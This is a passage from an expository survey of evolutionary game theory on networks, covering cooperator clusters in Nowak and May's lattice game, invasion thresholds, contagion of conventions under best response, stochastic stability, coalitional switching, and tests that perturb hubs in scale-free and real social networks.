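The calculations show what a block does once it exists, but not how it comes to exist. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, measured this for Nowak and May's game. Each simulation began with cooperators and defectors in equal proportions at random positions on a 100×100 grid, and ran for about 100 steps of imitate-the-best. There were 1,000 runs for each value of b:

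| b | Share of cooperators at the end | Unchanging clusters of cooperators per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 88% | 0.4 |
| 1.60 | 43% | 0 |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 23 |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 5 |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.8 |

When b was above 5/3, every surviving cluster was a full rectangle of at least 3×3, as the hand calculation predicts. At b = 1.70, about three quarters were exactly 3×3. Most runs ended with no cooperators, even though half the population cooperated at the start. A 3×3 block survives when surrounded by defectors, but random starts rarely produce one that lasts through the first few steps.

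Stray cooperators are part of the reason. A defector facing the middle of a side earns 3b from the block. With two more cooperators on its other side, it earns 5b, which is 8.5 at b = 1.7. This is more than the cooperator at the centre of the block earns, so the cooperators beside the defector switch. Above b = 2, one stray cooperator is enough. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* also describes the need for clear edges, with no defectors inside the block and no "satellite" cooperators close to it. A test that places a block in an otherwise uniform population leaves out this interference.

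Segovia-Martin argues that cooperation collapses near 5/3 because too few growing clusters form, even though rectangles can still grow. This is convincing for the fall from 88% to 21%. Rectangles still grow at b = 1.65, but the irregular clusters that start most of the growth at lower values of b no longer do. The argument doesn't explain the final drop at 5/3, because the sides of rectangles stop advancing at exactly that value. The long-run figure may also be higher than 21%, since many clusters were still changing when the runs ended and Nowak reports about 30% for this range.

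A second set of runs replaced the grid with a random network in which everyone still had eight neighbours. Cooperation declined at much lower values of b, falling to 19% at b = 1.45. At high b, more clusters survived than on the grid. At b = 1.75 there were almost three per run, compared with seven per 100 runs on the grid. Most were stars, in which one cooperator's eight neighbours all cooperate but have no links to each other. The hub earns 8, so its neighbours copy it even though they earn only 1 each. Among defectors with no other cooperators nearby, a star persists for any b below 8, but it cannot grow because the surrounding defectors are linked only to its low-scoring members.

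A star and a 3×3 block both consist of one cooperator and its eight neighbours. Segovia-Martin suggests that when b is high, the most common surviving clusters on any network of equal degree will contain a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. This remains a conjecture because the simulations covered only two networks, both of degree eight.

### What randomness does to the thresholds

Randomness can enter when individuals update one at a time in random order or when they choose at random whom to copy. Hauert found that random order made surprisingly little difference. It smoothed some of the abrupt changes and slightly reduced cooperation. The 3×3 blocks that persist without growing survived random order, but random copying destroyed them.

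The payoffs of the 3×3 block explain why. At b = 1.8, a cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 5.4. Under imitate-the-best, the cooperator copies the centre, which earns 8, and keeps cooperating. Under pairwise imitation, it compares itself with one randomly chosen neighbour at a time, so it will eventually be compared with the defector and can copy it.

Random updating also hurts clusters that are able to grow, because it makes their edges uneven. A defector on a straight edge touches three cooperators. If the defectors on either side of it become cooperators first, it touches five, and its payoff rises from 3b to 5b. Nowak notes that irregular boundaries favour defectors for this reason, although a 3×3 block of cooperators still spread at b = 1.59 when individuals updated in random order.

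Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008), in *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation*, studied how a few cooperators invade a population of defectors. In successful invasions, cooperators and defectors first settled into a local balance, and the mixture then spread outwards at a steady pace. The mixture formed one large cluster with specks of defectors inside it under favourable conditions, and many compact clusters under harsher ones.

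Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, compared the donation game with the snowdrift game on a lattice with eight neighbours per player and pairwise imitation. They put a square block of cooperators in the middle of a 125×125 grid of defectors and counted an invasion as successful if cooperators reached the boundary. They ran 1,000 trials for each setting, with blocks of 3×3, 5×5 and 15×15.

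In the donation game, invasions failed once c/b exceeded about 0.15, so cooperators needed b/c above roughly 6.7, compared with only 4 for the 3×3 block under imitate-the-best. Starting size also mattered, especially near the threshold, because small blocks often died out by chance where large ones would almost certainly have succeeded. With larger starting blocks, the probability of success fell more abruptly from one to zero as c/b rose, so the sharp threshold reappears when the initial group is large enough for chance effects to average out.

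Near that threshold, the surviving clusters had about 60 members on average. Fu and colleagues measured each cluster's shape by subtracting the share of its cooperators' links that led to defectors from the share that led to other cooperators. The difference always stayed above 0.5, so cooperators had at least three times as many links to each other as to defectors. A 3×3 block scores only 0.11 on this measure, and the smallest full square above 0.5 is 6×6. The smallest block that can grow under imitate-the-best is therefore a poor guide to the size cooperators need to last when copying is random.

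In the snowdrift game, by contrast, starting size had no effect. Here v is the cost of cooperating relative to the net benefit of mutual cooperation. A lone cooperator earns 8(1 − v) and the defectors around it earn 1 + v, so it can hold its place if v is below 7/9, or about 0.78. Invasions in the simulations stopped succeeding at the same value. Each individual does best by differing from its neighbours, so cooperators formed thin, branching clusters, and for v above about 0.32 they had more links to defectors than to each other. A single mutant is therefore enough to test whether cooperation can invade in this game.

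Fu and colleagues also found that the grid often reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game. In a well-mixed population, a share 1 − v would cooperate, which is 22% at v = 7/9. On the grid, cooperators disappeared when v exceeded 7/9.

With noisier copying, the threshold also changes character. Hauert and Szabó (2025), in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*, simulated the donation game on a grid with four neighbours. An individual compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with probability

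1 / (1 + e^(−d/K)),

where d is the neighbour's payoff minus its own, with b set to 1, and K is the amount of noise. Copying a neighbour who earned less is unlikely when K is small, but it can happen.

At K = 0.1, cooperators lasted only if the benefit was more than 47 times the cost (c/b below about 0.021). A 2×2 block on the same grid under imitate-the-best needs a benefit only 4 times the cost. As c/b approached the threshold, the long-run share of cooperators fell continuously to zero, in proportion to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.58. Halving the distance removes about a third of the remaining cooperators. The threshold depends on K, so no single value of b/c determines whether cooperators last on this grid.

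Such thresholds are hard to locate by simulation. Near them, Hauert and Szabó needed grids more than 1,000 individuals wide and runs of over a million generations, because a small population can lose its last cooperators by chance even when a larger one would keep them.

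## Testing conventions when people choose the best reply

Under best response, people choose the strategy that works best given what their neighbours are using, rather than copying whoever does well. For example, someone might pick the video format that works best with what their friends own. The rule is short-sighted because people don't anticipate that their neighbours may switch too, but economists often use it to study conventions.

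### How many neighbours it takes

In the coordination game, B is the better reply for a person with a share m of B players among their neighbours if 1 + 2m > 2(1 − m), that is, if m is above 1/4. For any coordination game, the switching threshold is

q = [E(A,A) − E(B,A)] / [E(A,A) − E(B,A) + E(B,B) − E(A,B)],

which here is 1/(1 + 3). This is the same number as the invasion barrier, but it now applies to each person's own neighbours. A resident with eight neighbours switches once three of them play B, even if everyone else in a population of a million plays A. At exactly a quarter the two strategies tie, and people are assumed here to keep the one they have.

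On the grid with eight neighbours, four B players in the shape of a T are enough to take over. Each has at least two B neighbours, so none has a reason to return to A. The residents in the two inner corners of the T have three B neighbours and switch, completing a 2×3 block. The residents next to the middle of each long side then also have three B neighbours, and the block keeps growing. Under imitate-the-best, the same four would survive, but their group would not grow.

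### Groups that keep B and groups that keep A

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gave a general test for where such a spread stops. The test uses a group's cohesion, which is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has within the group. A group that switches to B keeps it if its cohesion is above 1/4, because every member then has enough B neighbours whatever outsiders do. A community of residents keeps A if its cohesion is above 3/4, because fewer than a quarter of any member's neighbours can ever play B.

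Only such communities can stop a cohesive group of B players from spreading. Suppose B has spread as far as it can. Everyone still playing A has at most a quarter of their neighbours on B, or they would switch. Each of them therefore has at least three quarters of their neighbours playing A, so together they form such a community (or are exactly at the threshold, where a tie in payoffs leaves them playing A).

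In the easiest case, a ring, everyone has two neighbours, and a single B neighbour is enough to make B the better reply. A lone B player has no B neighbour, so they return to A if they reconsider before either neighbour does. But if a neighbour reconsiders first, that neighbour switches to B, and each of the two now has a B neighbour. If all three are equally likely to go first, the lone B player reverts one time in three.

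An adjacent pair keeps its strategy, and the strategy spreads. Each member has one B neighbour out of two, and so does the resident on each side of the pair, who therefore switches, followed by the next resident along. If everybody reconsiders in every round, the pair's strategy takes over a ring of 100 people in 49 rounds. No group of residents can stop it, since any group smaller than the whole ring has a cohesion of at most 1/2.

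Timing also matters for the lone B player. If everybody reconsiders at once, the B player switches to A while both neighbours switch to B, and on a ring with an even number of people, people end up switching back and forth forever. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, points out that such cycles end once people sometimes miss a chance to revise. Morris shows more generally that the order in which people revise does not affect whether some finite group can take over, except when payoffs put the game exactly at a threshold.

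### Communities that hold out

In another network, people live in communities of four along a line. Each person has five neighbours: the other three members of their community and one person in each of the two adjacent communities. If a whole community switches to B, each member has three B neighbours out of five and nobody reverts. But everyone in the next community has only one B neighbour, or 20%, and stays with A. A single A community between two B communities switches to B, because each member has two B neighbours. Two adjacent A communities keep A, because four of each member's five neighbours are inside the pair.

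Both conventions can therefore last side by side, which is impossible in a well-mixed population under best response. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, suggest that this may help explain social polarisation. They simulated best response on several kinds of network, including the coauthorship links of 1,024 researchers, and concluded that communities helped people reach the convention with the higher payoff. The line of communities shows why this advantage has limits, since the links that let four people keep a better convention also let the communities beyond them keep a worse one.

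Morris defines a network's contagion threshold as the highest switching threshold at which some finite group can take over an infinite population. B needs a quarter of a person's neighbours, so it can spread where the contagion threshold is above 1/4:

| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold | Can a finite group spread B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Grid including diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | Yes |
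| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | Only if ties favour B |
| Line of communities of four | 5 | 1/5 | No |
| Tree | 5 | 1/5 | No |

On a tree where everyone has k neighbours, the threshold is 1/k, so the tie in this game occurs at k = 4, as it did under birth-death updating.

How much people's acquaintances overlap matters more than how many they have. Morris compares two ways of arranging 200 million people with 500 acquaintances each. If acquaintances have no other acquaintances in common, one person can reach over half the population in three steps. If people stand in a circle and know the 250 on either side, the typical distance between two people is 200,000 steps. B would spread much more easily round the circle. In a block of 127 adjacent B players, each member has 126 B neighbours, just over a quarter of the total, and the people just outside the block have at least as many. In an infinite network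 without overlap, the contagion threshold is 1/500, because each new person is acquainted with only one member of the spreading group.

No contagion threshold can be above 1/2. If people adopt a strategy only when more than half their neighbours use it, each new adopter has more neighbours who use it than neighbours who don't, so each adoption reduces the number of links between users and non-users. A finite group starts with a finite number of such links, so the spread must stop. Only a strategy that is the best reply when half the neighbours use it, which game theorists call risk-dominant, can spread this way. In the running example, B is risk-dominant and also has the higher payoff, but in some other games the risk-dominant convention has the lower payoff.

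Two groups of B players can spread together even when neither would spread alone, so a test with a single group can miss this. On the square grid, a 2×2 block of B players neither grows nor shrinks, because each resident beside it has one B neighbour out of four. If another such block lies one space away, the resident between them has two B neighbours and switches, and the two blocks begin to merge. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that on this grid, a risk-dominant strategy always spreads if each person has some small, independent chance of starting with it. In a large enough population, some of the scattered groups are close enough to spread together.

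### Which convention lasts when people make errors

So far we have assumed that someone deliberately places the B players. To find out whether a convention would collapse without this intervention, economists add rare errors to the model. People usually choose the best reply, but with a small probability ε they do something else, perhaps because they are experimenting or are new to the custom. Every convention then fails eventually. A convention is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the population spends in it does not approach zero as ε does.

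The stochastically stable convention is the one that takes more errors to leave. In a well-mixed population of 100, it takes 25 simultaneous errors to move from A to B and 75 to move back, so B is stochastically stable. However, the population may not reach B within any realistic time. If everyone reconsiders in every round and errs 1% of the time, the chance of at least 25 errors in one round is about one in 10²⁷.

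On a ring of 100, two adjacent people err in the same round about once every 100 rounds, and B then takes over the whole ring in another 49 rounds. Ellison (1993) concluded more generally, in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, that history decides which convention people follow in large populations where everyone meets everyone, but evolutionary forces can decide it where people interact with a few neighbours.

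Weidenholzer gives the argument for rings where everyone has d neighbours on each side. A block of d adjacent people can start the spread of a risk-dominant strategy, and a block of d + 1 is certain to. The wait for it to take over is therefore of order 1/εᵈ, however many people there are. Dislodging it from a ring of N people takes at least N/(d + 1) errors, because they must break up every block of d + 1. The risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one if N is above (d + 1)², which is 25 when each person has eight neighbours.

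Opolot's *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* extends this reasoning to games with more than two strategies and to similar rings with an odd number of neighbours. A strategy can spread by contagion when its switching threshold is at most one minus the highest cohesion of any group in the network. The number of errors needed to start the spread then has a limit that depends on the smallest group with a cohesion of at least 1/2. The number needed to reverse it grows with the network's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two people, because the errors have to reach every part of the network. Above some diameter, reversing the spread takes more errors than starting it, and only the strategies that spread by contagion remain stochastically stable.

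Networks can shorten the wait even without contagion in Morris's sense. In the line of communities, best response alone cannot spread B beyond the community where it starts. But if two members of an A community switch to B by mistake at the same time, the other two each have two B neighbours and may switch before the first two return to A. After that, a single mistake is enough to let the next community switch, because its other three members then each have one B neighbour outside the community and one inside. The wait for B to take over the line is of order 1/ε², however long the line is. Morris credits Young with the general condition, which is that everyone belongs to a small, close-knit group.

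Large random networks lack such groups. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, studied random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and one B neighbour is too few to make B the better reply. They proved that the number of errors needed grows without limit as the population grows. At B's threshold of 1/4, this applies to networks with five or more neighbours per person, so a sparse network doesn't guarantee a quick change.

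These predictions also depend on everyone having the same error rate. Weidenholzer illustrates a criticism by Bergin and Lipman with a well-mixed population of 101, where leaving the less risky convention takes 60 errors and leaving the other takes 40. If people err with probability ε in the less risky convention but only ε² in the other, those 40 errors are as unlikely as 80 errors of probability ε, so the prediction reverses. It would not reverse on a large ring, because a few errors still start the contagion, while the number needed to undo it grows with the population.

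With two strategies and equal error rates, the ring and the well-mixed population favour the same convention, but with three strategies they may favour different ones. Weidenholzer describes a game, originally Young's, in which a well-mixed population spends nearly all its time in one convention, while a ring where each player has two neighbours spends nearly all its time in another.

### When neighbours agree to switch together

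If errors are independent, the probability that m particular people switch at once is of order εᵐ. If ε is 1%, the nine people in a 3×3 block would all switch in the same round with probability 10⁻¹⁸. This estimate is reasonable if each person misreads the situation or experiments privately, but it makes little sense for nine colleagues who discuss which software to use.

When people make errors independently, a joint switch that benefits two people is far rarer than a switch that harms one person acting alone. Newton (2012), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, instead gives profitable joint switches more weight than unprofitable individual ones, treating a group's agreement as one event with its own probability. Sawa (2014), in *Coalitional stochastic stability in games, networks and markets*, treats individual and joint switches together, with people responding to how much the new arrangement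 would improve their payoffs. Newton and Angus go further and let small connected groups switch together without any error, as a normal part of revising their strategies, provided no member loses by it.

Agreement is plausible when people can talk to each other, trust each other to follow through and see the benefit. For strangers, or animals that cannot make agreements, it is safer to assume independent errors. *Maxmin, coalitions and evolution* (Newton and Naono, 2025) studies whether evolution favours making decisions jointly.

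In the coordination game, a group needs more cohesion to agree to switch to B than to keep B afterwards. In a population of A players, everyone earns 2 on average. A person with a share m of neighbours inside the switching group would earn 1 + 2m, which is at least 2 only if m is at least 1/2. A group can agree to adopt B if its cohesion is 1/2 or more, while a cohesion above 1/4 stops members from returning to A one at a time.

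The 3×3 block on the square grid passes this test. The corner members would earn 2 as before, and the other five would gain. Agreement also lets the block grow where individual best response leaves it stuck. Two adjacent residents just outside its edge earn 1.5 each, but if both switch, each has two B neighbours and earns 2. In the line of communities, any four people who share a community can raise their payoffs from 2 to at least 2.2 by switching together. Two adjacent A communities can therefore no longer hold out indefinitely, as they could against individual switching. According to Newton and Angus, a group that resists must have few links to outsiders and must also contain no smaller group that would profit from switching together.

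Players can also undo a change by agreeing to return to A together. In a 2×2 block of B players on the grid with eight neighbours, each player has three B neighbours and earns 1.75. A player who returned to A alone would earn 1.25, so the block survives when players revise individually. But if all four return together, each earns 2. Players with more than half their neighbours on B cannot be persuaded in this way, because they already earn more than any A player could.

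Newton and Angus showed that this can slow the spread of a better convention throughout a population. In their game, two people who follow the old convention earn 1 each, two who follow the new one earn α > 1 each, and people who don't match earn nothing. On the square grid, the number of errors that determines the wait for the new convention is:

| Payoff α of the new convention | Only individuals switch | Groups of up to four can agree |
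|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 1 | 0 |

Two errors placed diagonally lead to a 2×2 block, whose members each earn 2α. If two adjacent members return to the old convention together, they earn 3 each, so they gain by switching back when α is below 1.5. A 3×3 block survives because its centre, whose neighbours all follow the new convention, cannot do better by switching, and the other members keep to the new convention because the centre does. Reaching that block takes three errors along a diagonal. When α is above 2, four people can agree to start a 2×2 block without any error.

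They found the same reversal in simulations on a real network, the friendships among 34 members of a karate club. At α = 1.1, with individuals erring 1% of the time, the new convention took about 56,000 periods on average to take over when only individuals switched. When groups of up to four could agree to switch together, it took over within 200,000 periods in only 10% of runs. At α = 2, agreement shortened the average wait from 4,740 periods to 469. The slowdown did not appear in every network they tried, and they proved that on a ring, agreement cannot increase the number of errors needed. In *Agency, potential and contagion*, Newton and Sercombe (2020) relate collective switching to a network's cohesion and individual switching to how close-knit its groups are.

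Allowing people to switch strategies together can also change which convention lasts. Newton and Angus analysed a game in which a safe strategy always earns 1 and a risky one earns 4/3 against itself and nothing otherwise. If people switch only individually, a population that plays safe is stochastically stable. They then let groups of up to eight agree to switch together in a network of cliques, where each person knows everyone in their own clique and one person outside it. In the long run, cliques of five to ten people play the risky strategy, and cliques of 18 or more play safe. A clique of three plays the risky strategy only if all its outside neighbours do.

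People may also switch together without agreeing to, for example because the same false report reaches a whole team. Newton and Angus modeled this by letting every member of a group err at the same time with probability ε. The switch is then a single event, as it is when members agree to switch, but they don't necessarily benefit from it. On a network of overlapping triangles, pairs at the edge of even a large group could do better by returning to the old convention if α was below 1.5.

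## Perturbing a simulated population that has settled down

Most social networks are irregular. Some people have two acquaintances and others have hundreds, and links cluster into communities. McAvoy and Allen's equations apply to such networks under weak selection, but no general formula exists for stronger selection. Researchers instead simulate the population, disturb it and watch what happens.

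The state they disturb is often a mixture. In a prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators may stay near 70% for thousands of steps while players at the edges of cooperating groups keep changing their minds. A quasi-equilibrium is a state like this, around which a population settles for a long time without proof that it is permanent. The majority strategy then plays the part of the resident strategy, and the test runs as follows:

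1. Start with random strategies and apply the update rule until the share of each strategy stops drifting.
2. Choose some players who use the majority strategy. In a clustered perturbation, they form a connected set.
3. Switch them all at once.
4. Apply the same rule for a fixed number of further steps.
5. Compare the shares with those in the same run before the switch.

An average over many runs is a poor baseline, because runs with identical settings can settle into different states. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) gives an example from a game in which players contribute to a common pool. The network is scale-free, where most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. When players tend to conform to those around them, each population ends up either cooperating or defecting throughout. An average of 60% cooperation then means that 60% of the populations cooperate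 fully and the other 40% defect fully.

### A group of coauthors

Luthi and colleagues (2007) ran this test on a network of 942 scientists linked by coauthorship of papers on genetic programming, a branch of computer science. Half the players, chosen at random, cooperated at the start. All players updated simultaneously by pairwise imitation, using a form of accumulated payoff and dividing payoff differences by a maximum that depended on both players' degrees.

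With R = 1, S = 0 and T = 1.3, about 73% of players in this network cooperated when P was 0.1, but only about 15% did when P was 0.2. Cooperators tended to occupy the best-connected positions, and within most tight communities all players used the same strategy.

Switching one player had no lasting effect. After 10,000 steps, Luthi and colleagues therefore chose a well-connected player who used the majority strategy and switched that player together with every neighbour who used the same strategy. They did this for four settings:

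| Game | Settings | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | P = 0.1, T = 1.5 | Cooperation sometimes fell a long way, but all runs tended back to their earlier levels, at different speeds |
| Prisoner's dilemma | P = 0.1, T = 1.7 | Cooperation fluctuated more, but tended to return |
| Prisoner's dilemma | P = 0.1, T = 1.9 | Cooperation fluctuated more, but tended to return |
| Hawk-dove | S = 0.1, T = 1.6 | Populations recovered easily |

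Luthi and colleagues show ten runs for each setting, out of many more, and give no recovery rate. After the switch, some populations that had settled at less cooperation than the others rose to the others' level. Luthi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network favours cooperation, and it may be. But these populations failed the test of stability, because a group's switch moved them permanently out of the state they had settled in.

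A worked example shows what the group's switch does to payoffs. Take a hub with 20 neighbours, each of whom has three other neighbours, and let everyone cooperate at first. With T = 1.5 and P = 0.1, the payoffs are:

| | Hub, accumulated | Each neighbour, accumulated | Hub, average | Each neighbour, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 20 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the hub defects | 30 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
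| The hub and all 20 neighbours defect | 2 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.15 |

When payoffs are accumulated and a hub defects alone, a neighbour that compares itself with the hub copies it with probability (30 − 3)/30, or 90%. But each neighbour that copies the hub lowers the hub's payoff by 1.4, because the hub then earns P from that link instead of T.

Switching the neighbours as well skips this first stage. The hub's payoff immediately drops to 2, while the neighbours earn 4.6 each, mostly by exploiting cooperators outside the group. A cooperator just outside the group with four neighbours earns 3 and may copy the defectors. One with 15 neighbours earns 14, and a group member that compares itself with this cooperator switches back about 42% of the time. So defection can spread among poorly connected players nearby until it reaches other well-connected cooperators, which fits the temporary losses that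 Luthi and colleagues saw at T = 1.5.

Unlike defectors, B players in the coordination game earn high payoffs when they play each other. The same hub would earn 40 if everyone played A and 60 if it and its neighbours switched to B. A network in which cooperation recovers from a group of defectors may therefore still be vulnerable to a group that switches to a better convention.

### Hubs in scale-free networks

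In 2006, Santos and Pacheco switched the strategy of the best-connected player in a population where everyone cooperated. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, let a mixed population settle first. Their scale-free networks had 10,000 players with four neighbours on average. They grew the networks one player at a time, linking each newcomer preferentially to players who already had many links.

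In their prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, P = S = 0 and T took the values 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. They also used three versions of the snowdrift game, and in the middle one T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0. After 10,000 steps, they switched between one and five cooperating hubs and gave the population 6,000 steps to recover. They perturbed 100 runs for each setting, with everyone updating at once. These are the approximate shares of runs that failed to recover:

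| Payoffs and update rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated, pairwise imitation | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Accumulated, imitate-the-best | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Average, either rule | No noticeable effect | No noticeable effect |

Switching a few players at random had no effect even with accumulated payoffs. Perc found a similar contrast when removing players instead of switching them. In *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013), cooperation survived random removals very well but declined rapidly under targeted removals.

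Imitate-the-best had fewer failures than pairwise imitation, even though it lets defection spread faster. One possible reason is that the weakest populations had collapsed before they could be perturbed. In 40 runs at T = 1.8, cooperation under imitate-the-best always fell at the start, and in about a fifth of the runs it never recovered, which left no cooperating majority to disturb. Another possible reason is that pairwise imitation is slow. Under that rule, cooperation also fell at the start and sometimes rose again only very late, so a few of the populations that had not recovered after 6,000 steps might have recovered later.

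### Why hubs matter when payoffs accumulate

With accumulated payoffs, a hub earns a lot because it plays many games. The cooperating hub in the example earns 20, while a defector with four neighbours can earn at most 6. The hub therefore never copies such a defector, but the defector may well copy the hub. High payoffs protect and spread a hub's strategy, whether the hub cooperates or defects.

Neighbours who copy a cooperating hub raise its payoff, and neighbours who copy a defecting hub lower it. A defecting hub linked to a cooperating one will therefore eventually earn less and may copy it. Szabó and Fáth, following work by Santos and colleagues, describe this as the basic mechanism by which scale-free networks support cooperation. This mechanism requires both hubs to have many neighbours, so that the random influence of everyone else is relatively small.

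The mechanism also explains why switching hubs does more damage than switching the same number of random players. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* reports that the players who always cooperate in a settled scale-free population form a single cluster, which contains the hubs. On random networks without hubs, they form several clusters, so if one is lost, cooperation can spread back from the others.

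Recovery requires another hub that still cooperates. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) uses a star of one hub and five outer players to show why. If the hub defects while the others cooperate, it earns 5T and they earn nothing. This gives them a strong incentive to copy the hub, and once they do, no cooperators are left to bring cooperation back.

Even with a second hub, cooperation can fail to recover. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) analyses two linked stars, where a cooperating hub can convert a defecting one back to cooperation. Adding players linked to both hubs can prevent this. These players switch between the two strategies, and whenever they cooperate, they raise the defecting hub's payoff. This can keep its payoff above the cooperating hub's long enough to turn these players back into defectors.

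Hubs lose their payoff advantage when payoffs are averaged, although many players can still see and copy them. A defecting hub whose neighbours all cooperate earns 1.5, the same as a defector whose only neighbour cooperates. A cooperating hub earns at most 1, which is less than a defector earns when more than about two thirds of its neighbours cooperate. Luthi and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that averaging leaves a hub extremely vulnerable to a defecting neighbour with only one link, because that neighbour earns the full T as long as the hub cooperates.

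The stability that Tomassini and colleagues found with average payoffs is less impressive than it looks, because cooperation before the perturbation was already much lower than with accumulated payoffs, and close to its level on regular and random networks. At high values of T, the population that withstood the perturbation probably consisted mostly of defectors. The difference in stability between average and accumulated payoffs is therefore partly due to differences in the populations that were perturbed.

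The two ways of counting payoffs are also the ends of a continuous range. Tomassini and colleagues divided each player's accumulated payoff by kᵈ, where d = 0 leaves it unchanged and d = 1 gives the average. Cooperation fell steadily as d rose, at every value of T. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) notes that charging players for maintaining their links also strongly inhibits cooperation.

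### Adding a constant to every payoff

Because accumulated payoffs depend on where the payoff table puts zero, adding a constant a to every entry also changes who copies whom. When player i compares itself with player j under pairwise imitation, the chance that i copies j changes by

a(kⱼ − kᵢ) / (D × the larger of kᵢ and kⱼ),

where D is the range of the payoff table and we cut off any result below 0 or above 1. The change is zero only if both players have the same degree.

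Suppose T = 1.8, R = 1 and P = S = 0, and a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours. All of them cooperate except one defector, whose only other neighbour also cooperates.

| Constant added | Hub's payoff | Defector's payoff | Chance that the defector copies the hub on comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 3.6 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 5 | 299 | 13.6 | 100% |

Subtracting 1 makes mutual cooperation worth nothing, so the hub gains nothing from its 49 cooperating neighbours and may copy the defector. In simulations by Tomassini and colleagues, this shift reduced cooperation.

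Adding 5 to each payoff lets hubs earn more than their poorly connected neighbors, whichever strategy the hubs play. A defecting hub surrounded by 50 defectors would earn 250, so a poorly connected cooperator beside it would still copy it. Without the constant, the same hub would earn nothing and its neighbors would stop copying it. Tomassini and colleagues found that with the constant added, some populations cooperated at high levels and others defected on a massive scale, probably because the outcome came to depend on which strategies the hubs had at the start.

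A hub test with accumulated payoffs can therefore give different results for games that are equivalent for any two players. The third way of counting, which Luthi and colleagues proposed in 2009, avoids this by subtracting from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Adding a constant to every payoff raises that guaranteed amount by the same constant, so the difference stays the same.

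In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself P by defecting. Tomassini and colleagues set P to zero, so their prisoner's dilemma results would be the same under the corrected measure, but their snowdrift results might change. In the snowdrift version with S = 0.5, a player can guarantee itself 0.5 by cooperating, and accumulated payoffs give a hub that amount for every neighbour. The choice of zero point for payoffs may partly explain the high failure rate in the snowdrift game.

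### When a single switch is enough

The coauthorship network absorbed single switches, but other social networks may not. In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003) simulated Nowak and May's game on an email network, a karate club and two internet communities. All players updated at once by imitate-the-best, and each had a probability, typically 0.1% per step, of taking the opposite strategy by mistake.

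Over 100 million steps, the share of cooperators was usually near one of a few distinct levels, staying there for a long time before jumping to another. These levels depended on the network and on T, but not on how often players made mistakes.

To find out what caused the jumps, Holme and colleagues stopped the mistakes, switched one player and let the population settle again. Since a settled population often cycles through several configurations, they compared the old configuration with the one in the new cycle that differed from it by the fewest players. This kept them from mistaking an ordinary step of the cycle for a lasting change.

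A single switch could move the population to another quasi-equilibrium. In one run, the share of cooperators fell from about 65% to about 35% after a switch. When Holme and colleagues made no switch, the share changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

Only a few players could trigger such a change, and all those with the largest effects had at least 111 neighbours. But having many neighbours was not enough. On average, only five or six of the ten best-connected players were among the ten whose switch had the greatest effect.

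The 34-member karate club shows why. In one of its quasi-equilibria, the population alternates between two configurations. The best-connected member, with 17 neighbours, defects in both. If this member switches to cooperation in the first configuration, it earns 4 while a defecting neighbour earns 5.6, so it switches back in the next step and almost nothing changes. If it switches one step later, in the second configuration, the whole club cooperates in the following step. A test that switches a hub at only one moment can therefore miss a vulnerability. With synchronous updating, the test should repeat the switch at each point of the cycle.

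### Why the coauthors recovered

Size does not explain the difference between these networks. Luthi and colleagues described the network in Holme's study as much smaller than their own, but this is true only of the karate club. The other three had between 29,000 and 50,000 members.

The update rules are a more plausible explanation. Under imitate-the-best, all 20 neighbours of a defecting hub copy it in the next step if it has the highest score they can see. Under pairwise imitation, each neighbour in the earlier example has a one in four chance of comparing itself with the hub, and if it does, it copies the hub 90% of the time. On average, four or five neighbours copy the hub in the first step. By then the hub earns less, so the others are less likely to copy it.

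The timing of updates has a similar effect. Tomassini and colleagues found that under imitate-the-best, updating players one at a time in random order produced more cooperation and much smaller fluctuations than updating everyone at once. The first few neighbours to copy a defecting hub reduce its payoff before the rest update, which can stop an avalanche. Under pairwise imitation, timing made little difference in either the scale-free or the coauthorship network, because neighbours already copy at different times by chance.

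The links among hubs also matter. If the hubs have links to each other, they tend to adopt the same strategy, and one that switches soon switches back. If they don't, different hubs can hold different strategies and keep their surroundings with them. Holme and colleagues counted links among the ten best-connected members of each large network and compared the result with random networks where everyone had the same degree as before:

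| Network | Average number of links each top-ten member has to the other nine | Expected in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| First internet community (pussokram.com) | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Second internet community (nioki.com) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Email | 1.8 | 4.9 |

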